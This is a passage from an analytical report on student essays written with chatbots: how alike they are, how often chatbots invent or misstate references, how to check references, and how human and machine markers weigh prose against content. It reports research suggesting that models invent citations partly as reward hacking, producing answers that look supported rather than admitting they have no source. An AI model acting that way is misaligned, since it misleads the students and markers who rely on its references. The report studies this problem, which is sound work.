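| Range of viewpoints | 1.62 (0.51) | 2.51 (0.58) |
| Logical connections | 2.64 (0.47) | 4.11 (0.30) |
| Originality of structure | 1.51 (0.49) | 2.01 (0.11) |

Nearly every GPT-5-mini essay scored about 2 for originality of structure. This is higher than the average student's score but still low, and it fits Herbold's finding that every chatbot essay began its last section with the same two words. The scores for depth of argument and range of viewpoints varied at least as much as the students' did. But these scores don't measure whether the content was the same, because two essays that scored 3 for depth could make opposite arguments.

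The researchers also had GPT-5-mini revise all the student essays. When the prompt asked only for an improved essay, the average score for logical connections rose from 2.09 to 4.07 in the weakest third of essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 in the strongest third, leaving the two groups almost equal. The chatbot revisions in Abdulhai's experiment similarly moved essays in a common direction. Scores for depth of argument also became more uniform, with the standard deviation falling from 0.27 to 0.20. But when the prompt specifically asked for a stronger argument, with counterarguments and rebuttals, the standard deviation rose to 0.37, and the average depth score was higher than with the general prompt.

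A chatbot that only comments on a draft appears to make writers' ideas very little more alike. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) studied 247 people who wrote short essays alone, with one model (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both models in different roles. The models gave feedback of up to 50 words at a time. The average similarity of the writers' key points was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one model and 0.737 with two. The increase with one model was statistically significant but tiny.

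### Would a different chatbot help?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that a class using several chatbots would not produce much more varied essays than a class using one. The study put 100 open-ended requests to many models and found that answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original researchers compared these figures only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence.

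The objection weakens the finding but does not eliminate it. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. They also found that users can reliably increase variety by changing the prompt.

The original study did not compare models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does, for 23 models in 13 languages. Similarity averaged 0.857 between answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Most pairs of models were more alike than people were, with the human baseline at 65.7 on a scale of 100. Switching chatbots therefore adds some variety, but less than asking different people. Moon and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller task, in which 66 models listing uses for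 a brick covered a narrower range of ideas than people did.

None of these cross-model comparisons tested full-length coursework essays. A metaphor or an item in a list of uses expresses a single idea, but two 1,500-word essays can make the same main points with different evidence and reasoning.

Readers who see many chatbot texts may also learn to recognise them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that 56% of applicants in the latest admissions cycle submitted at least one essay that detection software judged to be mainly written by a chatbot. Essays had improved since ChatGPT's release, but applicants with flagged essays were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants without them. Admissions officers could often tell which essays were chatbot-written, and they gave lower ratings to those they suspected. Sameness may have been one of the clues,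 but the officers could just as well have recognised the essays by their polished style.

### Poy's two texts on Argentine labour history

Lucas Poy, who writes about labour history, tried to find out how much of the generic quality comes from how people use chatbots. In October, he published two chatbot texts in *A small experiment in academic writing* (Poy, 2026). Both are about how historians have written about pre-1930 labour in Argentina, a subject he knows very well.

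For Text A, Poy gave Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest models, a one-sentence prompt asking for 1,500 words of academic prose. He found no glaring errors in the result, but thought it superficial and often slightly misleading. It placed the arrival of professional labour history in the 1960s and 1970s, although the decisive period in Argentina was the 1980s, and it reported a turn towards microhistory that never happened. It had no references and named only one historian, the Englishman E. P. Thompson. It described the field as "fiercely contested" but did not contrast any historians' positions.

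Poy also describes a test for whether an essay lacks specific detail. He says most of the sentences would still work if you replaced the Argentine names with Chilean, Mexican or Italian ones.

For Text B, Poy used Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model search the web, save files and work for a long time without supervision. He told it to research the subject for 15 minutes, take notes, list any sources it couldn't get, and avoid the filler typical of AI prose. After about 12 minutes it had collected 22 PDFs. Poy added six or seven of the missing works from his own files and told it to continue. It produced the text about 12 minutes later, and he did not write or edit any of it.

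The second process supplied what Text A lacked by having the model keep one file that matched each claim to its supporting passage, with page numbers, and another that recorded how much of each source it had read. Poy expected informed readers to recognise Text A as a chatbot's work within seconds, but he was less sure how they would judge Text B.

The model had read only part of some sources, had not checked every quotation against the scanned page, and never saw paywalled works that were missing from Poy's files. Poy also had to know enough to ask for research, and he had the right books on his computer. A student could do much the same with a reading list, but would otherwise have trouble judging what was missing.

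The experiment is one expert's judgement of two texts, and he knew how each was produced. He also changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the readings at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Giving Opus 5.5 the one-sentence prompt would have helped to separate their effects. Robin's experience with his daughter's essays is better evidence for the effect of the prompt, because the main change there was the added detail.

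A similar test suggests that the wording of the prompt may matter less than the materials available to the model. In *no more muddling through*, a blog post from August 2026, a historian describes giving Claude Fable 5 an old assignment from a course on the First World War, with little more instruction than "complete the assignment". The model also had six books and several articles that the historian had written or edited, and could search for open-access sources. It produced a research paper with footnotes, and every quotation and page number the historian checked was correct. The historian thought the writing dull and the findings "pretty boilerplate", but still considered it "an A to A+ paper".

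That paper had plenty of specific details, but its conclusions were still generic. The model had also chosen the topic, shell shock among Canadian soldiers, because the folder of readings supported it best. If every student in a class gave the same model the same folder, many might get well-referenced papers on shell shock.

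## Missing, invented and unsupported references

An essay can lack references where it needs them, cite works that don't exist, or cite real works that don't say what the essay claims. Markers notice missing references at once. They can usually expose an invented reference with a few minutes of searching, but to find out that a real source doesn't support a claim, they have to read it. Web search has made chatbots much better at citing works that exist, but they still often misstate what their sources say.

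### Missing references

A chatbot given only an essay question often leaves out references because the prompt doesn't ask for any. The one-sentence prompt in Poy's experiment produced a text with no references. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on chatbots that give health information to patients, found that the chatbots often gave their sources only when users asked for them.

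*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that ten models wrote 3,030 answers on academic topics without a single formal reference. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts told the models not to cite specific papers or authors. Naser concludes that models never cite spontaneously, but the result doesn't show what they do when a student pastes in a question and says nothing about references.

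Chatbots usually give as many references as they are asked for. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) requested at least five scholarly sources per essay. GPT-3.5 gave fewer than five in 12 of its 42 essays, but GPT-4 always gave at least five.

Missing references may also become rarer even when users don't ask for references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) on research-level mathematics. The 2026 models cited far more than the 2025 ones, but they had no internet access in the test and invented more references per answer in all four comparisons, several times as many in three. One plausible explanation in the paper is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so without those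 tools the models keep citing and make up references they would normally have looked up.

### How a model invents a reference

Without search, a model has to write references from memory. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model combines names, topic words and journals that often appear together in a field. References suit this process because their rigid format is easy to copy.

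Suppose the essay is about compulsory voting. "Lijphart" is a likely surname, because the political scientist Arend Lijphart has written about the subject. A year comes next, and many are plausible. The title will probably contain "compulsory voting", perhaps with "turnout" or "equality", and *Electoral Studies* is a likely journal. The volume and page numbers only have to be in a believable range. The result might be "Compulsory Voting and Political Equality", which Lijphart could easily have written for that journal but, in this made-up example, did not. Each piece is likely given the pieces before it, but the model never checks that they all belong to one publication.

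If thousands of training texts cite a work in the same form, the most likely continuation at each step is the correct one, and the model reproduces the real reference. The model may reproduce only part of the reference and make up the rest when a work appears only a few times in the training text.

The mistakes researchers find fit this account. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models that named a real paper usually got the journal and year right, but got the list of authors right only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the others. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found titles that merged two similar studies and identification numbers that were off by a digit or two.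 When ChatGPT-5 got the journal wrong, it often got the volume and page numbers wrong too.

Walters and Wilder found that 98% of the invented articles in the essays they studied were attributed to real journals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also each invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, but more than half of GPT-3.5's invented chapters were attributed to books that don't exist either.

Training may also encourage models to answer when they should say that they don't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences rewards answers that look supported. A rater who doesn't look up the references will probably prefer an answer with a tidy list of them to an admission that the model has none. This would add to the memory problem, since a model with perfect recall would have no need to invent references.

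### How often models invent references

The best-known figures come from Walters and Wilder's test in April 2023, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 42 short literature reviews on topics typical of first-year composition courses, such as the purpose of Stonehenge or the effects of Brexit. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. Because GPT-4 gave nearly twice as many references per review, the number of invented references in each review fell less sharply than the percentage, from about 2.9 to 1.8.

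Chatbots invent more references on obscure topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025. It invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have been researched much less. For binge eating disorder, the rate rose from 17% in a general review to 46% in a narrower one on digital treatments. But GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination of disorder and question, so another run could give quite different figures. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* also reports high rates in neurocritical care, a small specialty, where GPT invented 27% of its references and Grok 50%.

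Naser tested ten models, most of them small and cheap and none able to search. The share of references counted as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, so newer models don't always invent fewer references. The rates depend heavily on how strictly the software matched references to databases. Naser counted near-matches as invented, but 71 of the 75 that were checked were real works. When near-matches count as real, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%.

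Naser's rates could also be too low because the totals appear to include prompts where the models only had to pick papers from a list, and nearly all of those papers would be real. This may also be why the paper's separate rates for requests for "recent" and "seminal" work are too high to fit its main table. The finding that models invent more references when asked for recent work is more believable than the rates themselves, since it held for all ten models. Recent papers have had less time to be cited, and some came out after the model's training data ended.

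The newest measurements of references given from memory are from April and July 2026, when Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models biomedical passages with one reference removed and asked for it. The models invented a reference 55% of the time overall, and the five models released in 2026 did so 35% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but only because it declined to answer about half the time, stating that it couldn't supply a reliable reference. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21% of the time.

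This task is harder than supplying references for an essay, because the models had to find a source for one particular sentence, whereas a student's chatbot can choose any suitable work on the subject. A suitable paper may not always have existed, since in 50 of the 69 passages the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself an invented one that had appeared in print. The 35% therefore illustrates the risk of pressing a model for a specific source and is not an estimate for essays.

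| Study | Model and date of test | Web search | References invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, April 2023 | No | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4, April 2023 | No | 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | Not stated | 20% |
| Naser | Ten mostly small models, published 2026 | No | 11.4–56.8%, or 9.3–23.8% with looser matching |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, April and July 2026 | No | 10.2–98.4% |
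| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, February–March 2026 | Available | 7.1% |

These rates are not a trend line, because the tasks, the subjects and the definitions of "invented" all differ.

### The chance of at least one invented reference

A low rate per reference can still produce a high rate per essay. If each reference has a chance *p* of being invented, it has a chance 1 − *p* of being real. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* references are real is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

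chance of at least one invented reference = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each reference has an independent probability *p* of being invented, the chance that an essay with 15 references contains at least one invented reference is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. This is about 84% at *p* = 11.4%, Naser's lowest rate, and about 14% at *p* = 1%.

| Chance per reference | 5 references | 15 references | 30 references |
|---|---|---|---|
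| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 11.4% | 45% | 84% | 97% |
| 18% (GPT-4 in 2023) | 63% | 95% | 99.7% |

Even if only 1 in 100 of a chatbot's references were invented, a marker with 100 of its essays, each with 15 references, would expect about 14 of the essays to contain at least one invented reference.

Errors evidently cluster in some answers rather than occurring independently. Bernstein and colleagues collected 350 answers from ChatGPT-5, with a median of eight references each, and 49% of the references were correct in every detail. If errors were independent, all the references would be correct in less than 0.4% of answers with eight references. In fact they were all correct in 28 of the 350 answers (8%). Some answers had fewer than eight references, but not enough to explain a gap this large. At the other extreme, one answer contained seven invented references.

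When *p* is an average and invented references cluster in some essays, the formula overestimates the share of essays that contain one. Suppose half a class writes about depression and half about body dysmorphic disorder, with 15 references each, and the chatbot invents references at the rates Linardon and colleagues found. About 60% of the essays on depression and over 99% of the others would contain an invented reference, or about 80% of the class. Putting the average rate of 17.5% into the formula gives 94%. The formula is still a good guide to how quickly small risks add up.

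### What web search changes

A chatbot with search can copy a reference from a page it has found, but it can also copy it incorrectly or cite from memory instead. In Bernstein's study, ChatGPT-5 could search but didn't have to, and it invented 7.1% of its references. The researchers didn't record which answers used search. They also counted any study missing from the medical database PubMed as invented, so some of the 7.1% may be real works.

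Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that chatbots cite. If an address didn't work, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If they found one, the page had existed and later gone offline. If not, they classified the address as probably never having existed. The archive is incomplete, so this method will wrongly count some real pages as invented.

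Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of the web addresses were dead for any reason, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. The models were mostly from 2025 or earlier. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead addresses had a saved copy, which suggests that the models generated them instead of copying them from search results.

The two deep research modes in the test differed widely. OpenAI's cited about 41 addresses per report, of which 3.5%, or one or two, had probably never existed. The version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 113, of which 13.3%, or about 15, had probably never existed. Nearly three quarters of the deep research addresses came from Google's system, so the combined rate of 10.7% that Rao and colleagues report for deep research, against 4.8% for ordinary search, mainly reflects that one product.

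Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests a web address and looks it up in the archive, and let three models run it on their own citations before finishing an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two details make this result a little less impressive. The paper also gives 1.8% as the share of GPT-5.1's final links that were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.6% being dead. And the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a website blocked it or required payment, although most of a sample of these turned out to be live. The model also has to act on the result, and a smaller one, GPT-5-nano, ran the check but kept suggesting addresses that had already failed it.

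### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link shows only that a page exists. For example, an essay might claim that compulsory voting raised turnout among poor Australians and link to a page about Australian turnout in general. The page is real and on topic, but it doesn't support the claim.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the number of citations whose source supports the statement, divided by the total number of citations. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of which support their statements, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. To measure missing citations, the paper defines thoroughness as the number of correct citations divided by the number of cases in which one of the sources supports one of the statements. The example has ten such cases, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10. A chatbot that gave only one citation, for a fact its source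 clearly supports, could have perfect accuracy but poor thoroughness.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting and consulting firm PwC checked the citations in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. A language model judged topic and support, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements and adjusted it. The table shows results for seven of the models.

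| Model | Link works | Right topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, and more than nine in ten led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of its claims had support. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the worst rate of invented references in Naser's test from memory, but was second-best at supporting its claims when it could search, so inventing references and making unsupported claims don't necessarily go together.

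More searching led to a larger share of unsupported claims. With a limit of two tool calls, which include searches, 79% of GPT-5.4's claims were supported. This fell to 46% with a limit of ten and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58% as the limit rose from two to 150. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, where a model with dozens of sources loses track of which fact came from which page.

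Some of the low scores probably come from the method. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences without a citation, including the model's own comments. The judge also failed claims in uncertain cases. A human reader would probably have passed more claims, especially in long reports with few citations per paragraph. I would be surprised if this explained the whole fall from 79% to 17%, but it might explain part of it.

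*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar problem when three Chinese models answered open research questions in biomedicine. A language model judged 4,649 of their citations to real works and rated 37% as supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it, and 16% as citing the wrong paper. A second judging model put the share of wrong papers at 11%. The partly supporting citations matter for essays because students also often cite sources that only partly support their claims.

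Neither study used student essays, and both relied on machine judges, so their percentages don't apply directly to coursework. Giving the chatbot the readings probably helps, since the paper Claude Fable 5 wrote for the historian had accurate references.

### OpenScholar and literature reviews

OpenScholar, which researchers described in Nature in February 2026, shows how much a system designed for references can improve on an ordinary chatbot. It searches 45 million scientific papers, drafts an answer from what it finds, and then criticises and revises the draft. *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement by Ai2, the American research institute that helped to build OpenScholar, presents the system as a remedy for chatbots that cite irrelevant work or invent sources.

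According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), researchers found no invented references in the chatbot OpenScholar's answers on computer science or biomedicine. Other models, working without OpenScholar's collection of papers, invented 78% to 98% of the titles they cited. Experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine also compared OpenScholar's summaries of research with ones by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. They preferred the summaries from one version of OpenScholar 51% of the time and those from another 70% of the time, but ChatGPT's only 31% of the time.

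The preference is less clear evidence of quality than the references are, partly because a win rate of 51% is close to a tie. OpenScholar's answers were also longer, averaging 706 or 1,447 words depending on the version, compared with 424 for the human answers. The researchers attribute its advantage mainly to broader and deeper coverage, which is easier to achieve in a longer answer.

A summary of research is also only part of an essay. The experts judged how well an answer covered the literature, but a marker would also want a thesis and a reason for including each study. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers say such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. But the result removes one common objection to chatbot essays, since a student can now get a well-referenced survey of some scientific fields for a few cents.

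### How to check a reference

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim it is cited for, and whether it is good enough for the purpose. Walters and Wilder used much the same procedure as Linardon and colleagues to check whether sources exist, and a marker can follow it too.

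1. Search for the title in Google Scholar. If nothing matches, search for the authors together, because the title may be slightly wrong.
2. Try other databases, such as PubMed for medicine or WorldCat for books.
3. Open the DOI, a permanent code that should lead to the article, and compare the title. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references in Linardon's study, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a working DOI proves little.
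4. Look through the volume and issue of the journal where the article should be, and search the publisher's website.
5. If the work exists, find the passage that the essay relies on and read it.

Checking a reference requires finding the work itself, not just a mention of it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only as citations in other papers. An invented reference in one published paper can therefore appear to confirm the same reference in a student's essay.

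A failed search doesn't prove that a reference was invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education, but manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in computer science papers, of which 739 proved invalid. A team of 16 needed about a month to check the flagged references. Old books, reports and works in other languages are often missing from databases. Wrong years and page numbers are ordinary mistakes that students often made before ChatGPT.

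Asking a chatbot whether its references are real is a poor substitute for searching for them. Walters and Wilder cite several early studies in which ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that references it had invented were real. Repeating the original request may be more useful, because invented references tend to change from one answer to the next. In Naser's data, 89% of references that a model gave at least twice in three attempts were real, compared with 29% of those it gave once. If those figures include papers that the models picked from a supplied list, they overstate how well the method works.

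A marker with 60 essays can't make all these checks for every reference. Checking only the two or three sources on which an essay's main claim depends will find fewer invented references than checking the whole list, but it will show whether the argument has any support. Even to check that a source exists, markers need enough detail to search for it. Markers at Reading didn't have that detail because the exams required no reference list.

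### What an invented reference proves about authorship

Walters and Wilder suggested in 2023 that invented references could help instructors identify ChatGPT's writing. They are still good evidence that a chatbot was involved somewhere, since making up a detailed and plausible article by hand takes a lot of effort. But Xu and colleagues point out that studies found citations of non-existent works long before chatbots, and authors have always copied references from one another without looking at the originals. A student could innocently copy an invented reference from a published paper.

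Published papers now contain many invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 111 million references in scientific papers with large databases, and used the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline for ordinary errors. From the increase since then, they estimate that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain about 147,000 invented references. Usually, a paper has a few invented references among many real ones. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of the invented references were still there in the published version. *Testing Our Foundations* reports three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

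The thin spread suggests that many of these authors took some references from a chatbot without checking them, though they may still have written the papers themselves. A student who worked like Ronnie in the Cambridge study, but asked ChatGPT for sources instead of searching for them, could likewise hand in an essay with original prose and invented references.

A clean reference list also doesn't show that a student wrote the essay. If 1% of a chatbot's references are invented, 86% of its essays with 15 references will contain no invented ones, and a student who runs an automatic check can remove most of those that remain. Students are most likely to be caught this way if they use a chatbot without search and don't check what it gives them.

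A student who cites an invented reference never read the work it names, because that work does not exist. A marker can take marks off for this without deciding who wrote the essay.

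## How far marks reward fluent prose over content

An essay can have an invented reference and a thesis that nobody would dispute and still get a good mark. One explanation is that the marker takes marks off for these faults, but good prose and a clear structure make up the loss. Another is that fluent prose makes the marker overrate the argument and the sources. A department can deal with the first problem by changing how it combines scores, but that would not correct the second, because the scores for argument and sources would already be too high.

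### Adding up four criteria

Suppose a department gives equal weight to language, structure, argument and sources. It could average the four scores, or it could average them and cap the overall mark at 39 for any essay that scores below the usual pass mark of 40 for argument. The table shows the results of both methods for two invented essays.

| | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 25% | 84 | 84 |
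| Structure | 25% | 76 | 76 |
| Argument | 25% | 36 | 52 |
| Sources | 25% | 44 | 44 |
| **Average** | | **60** | **64** |
| **With the rule on argument** | | **39** | **64** |

Essay A fails on argument and barely passes on sources, but its average is 60, an upper second. The marker has made no mistake, because the weights allow a strength to offset a weakness. Under the rule, the same essay fails.

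Essay B is probably closer to a typical chatbot essay, since Edinburgh's criteria put a generic argument in the 50s. The rule doesn't affect it, but weighting argument at 40%, sources at 30% and the other two at 15% each would reduce its mark to 58, a lower second.

Some real exams give language even more weight than this example does. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Estonian essay that pupils write at the end of upper secondary school. The essay carries 25 marks for content, 20 for spelling and grammar, 10 for style and 5 for structure, and markers place it on one of five levels for each. An essay on the lowest level for content and the highest for everything else would get 40 out of 60.

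A rule on argument also depends on an accurate argument score. If Essay A's prose led the marker to give its argument 41 instead of 36, the essay would pass with 61.

### Language and human markers

Researchers call it a halo effect when the quality of one feature changes the score for another. To test for it, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, prepared two answers to a question about economic globalization. One was well written but described globalization only broadly and cited nothing. The other answered every part of the question and used proper sources, but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Education students, most of them fairly new teachers, and business students marked one answer each, first without marking criteria and then with them.

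Writing mechanics carried only 10 of the 100 marks, but the polished answer averaged 68.2 and the correct one 58.8. Mechanics accounted for about 2.5 marks of that 9.4-mark gap. Most of the rest came from organisation and from two criteria about understanding, on which the correct answer should have scored higher.

These averages are less reliable than they look, because they come from 467 ratings and the four groups that Rezaei and Lovorn describe account for only 336. The other 131 ratings are all of the polished answer, and it is unclear who gave them. In the four groups, the education students preferred the polished answer by 68.0 to 58.5, while the business students scored the two almost equally, at 58.4 and 59.2. The business students had preferred the correct answer before they had the criteria. The experiment therefore shows that polish can outweigh content for some untrained markers,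 but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

Later studies use real pupils' texts and find smaller effects. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,300 judgments of English essays by 315 trainee teachers in Germany and Switzerland. Good language and good content each raised the scores for other qualities, but both effects were much smaller than the trainees' ability to tell better essays from worse ones.

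Spillover seems to be stronger with weaker writers. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (March 2026), Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues had 200 trainee primary teachers each score four stories by 12- and 13-year-olds learning English, and compared their scores with those of trained experts on nine criteria. Spelling and vocabulary influenced the scores for other criteria most. The trainees scored a story's effect on the reader according to such features rather than the effect as the experts judged it. More than three quarters of the trainees had never assessed an English text before.

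Trüb and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which researchers improved the organisation of school essays. Teachers then gave the essays higher scores for the support of arguments, as well as for vocabulary, grammar and spelling. Markers regularly praise the organisation of chatbot essays, so a similar effect could raise those essays' scores for argument.

Other studies found that markers care most about content. In *Professors' Ratings of Language Use and Rhetorical Organizations in ESL Compositions*, Mendelsohn and Cumming describe a 1979 experiment in which Freedman rewrote essays to make them stronger or weaker in content, organisation, sentence structure or mechanics. Twelve raters judged 96 of these essays, and content and organisation influenced their ratings most. Mendelsohn and Cumming also describe a study of over 200 papers from third-year university courses, which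 found that supporting detail was by far the best predictor of the grade.

Mendelsohn and Cumming's experiment suggests that the weight given to language depends on the marker. In 1986, they asked 26 university teachers to rank eight compositions by engineering students whose first language wasn't English. The compositions had similar content but differed in language and organisation. One was well organised but had poor language. Engineering professors ranked it near the bottom, at 6.9 on average, while teachers of English as a second language ranked it at 3.3. When asked about their criteria, all the engineering professors said that language mattered most.

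Most of this research concerns trainees or second-language writers, and none of it tests how experienced university markers respond to chatbot essays. The closest evidence comes from the Oxford marker who identified every chatbot commentary but still gave them respectable marks. The prose evidently did not mislead that marker, so the weight given to structure and style is a more likely explanation for the marks than a halo effect.

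### Time and unchecked references

Markers under time pressure may rely more on first impressions. In Lohmann and colleagues' study, trainees who spent longer and went back and forth between essays judged them more accurately. But the trainees chose how long to spend, so the more accurate ones may have just been more careful. Trainees with more experience of assessing texts tended to be slightly less accurate.

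University markers often have little time. Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* reports that, during a dispute over marking pay at SOAS, a university in London, a union officer estimated that reading a 3,000-word essay once takes about 13 minutes. The union had an interest in showing that marking takes a long time, but the figure follows from an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute. It excludes time for rereading the argument, writing feedback and looking up sources.

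Very little direct evidence exists on whether markers check references. Rezaei and Lovorn's polished answer had no citations, but the raters gave it an average of 8.65 out of 15 for citing sources. The question had not asked for citations, which may have made some raters lenient, and at least one rater misused the scale by awarding 22 out of 15. Still, if people can give credit for missing references, they could easily give it for invented ones in perfect format. A better test would plant invented references in coursework and count how many markers report them.

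### Three models marking 761 psychology assignments

Students already ask chatbots to estimate their marks, and some university staff have started experimenting with machine marking. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Cambridge, compared machine marks with the official marks for 761 psychology assignments, of which 456 came from Manchester Metropolitan University, 172 from Nottingham and 133 from Cambridge. The 125 students who volunteered their work had submitted it between 2022 and 2025 (University of Cambridge, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*). The Cambridge essays were all written in supervised exams, the Manchester ones were all coursework, and the Nottingham ones were a mixture.

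In March 2026, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the assignments without seeing any marked examples. They first tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments. The prompts varied in how much of the marking criteria they included, whether they gave the usual spread of marks, and whether the model had to score each criterion or choose a degree class first. The researchers then used each model's most accurate prompt on the remaining 608 assignments. The table shows how often the models chose the same degree class as the human markers.

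| University | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 54.7% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Nottingham | 47.8% | 47.8% | 56.5% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 36.8% | 35.4% | 34.3% |

The university's announcement rounds the range to 35–65%. Even the higher figures are less impressive than they sound, because so many essays get an upper second. At Cambridge, 53% of the test essays had marks in the 60s, so a marker who gave every essay 65 would have matched the class 53% of the time. At Manchester Metropolitan, giving every essay 65 would have matched the class 36% of the time, about as often as the models did.

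The models had some ability to rank essays. At Cambridge, the correlation between GPT-5.4's marks and the human marks was 0.67, where 1 would mean that they ranked the essays identically. In older studies that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers of psychology work was typically between 0.47 and 0.93. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models' correlations with human marks were lower, at 0.34 to 0.43.

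All three models pulled marks towards the middle. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models typically put them about three apart. On average, they gave work with a human mark below 50 nearly 12 marks more than the human markers did, and first-class work about 12 fewer. Some of this would happen with any two markers who disagree, because when one gives an unusually high mark, the other will tend to give a more ordinary one. But at every university, the models' marks were also less spread out than the human marks.

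Telling the models not to bunch their marks together improved none of them, and giving them the full marking criteria made Gemini less accurate. Combining the three models didn't help much either, because they made similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of the writing, including length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and errors. From these features and the student's university, a simple statistical model could predict 38.5% of the variation in the average machine marks, 32% to 36.5% for the individual marking models, and 11.1% for the human marks. More complex sentences went with higher machine marks but had no detectable connection with human marks.

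Consistency probably explains part of the difference. A model gives nearly the same mark each time it reads an essay, whereas human marks vary with the marker in ways that no feature of the text can predict. The pattern also wasn't uniform. At Nottingham, fewer than half of the features correlated more strongly with machine marks than with human ones. A correlation can't show that a model rewarded long sentences as such, since the students who wrote them may also have had other strengths that raised their machine marks.

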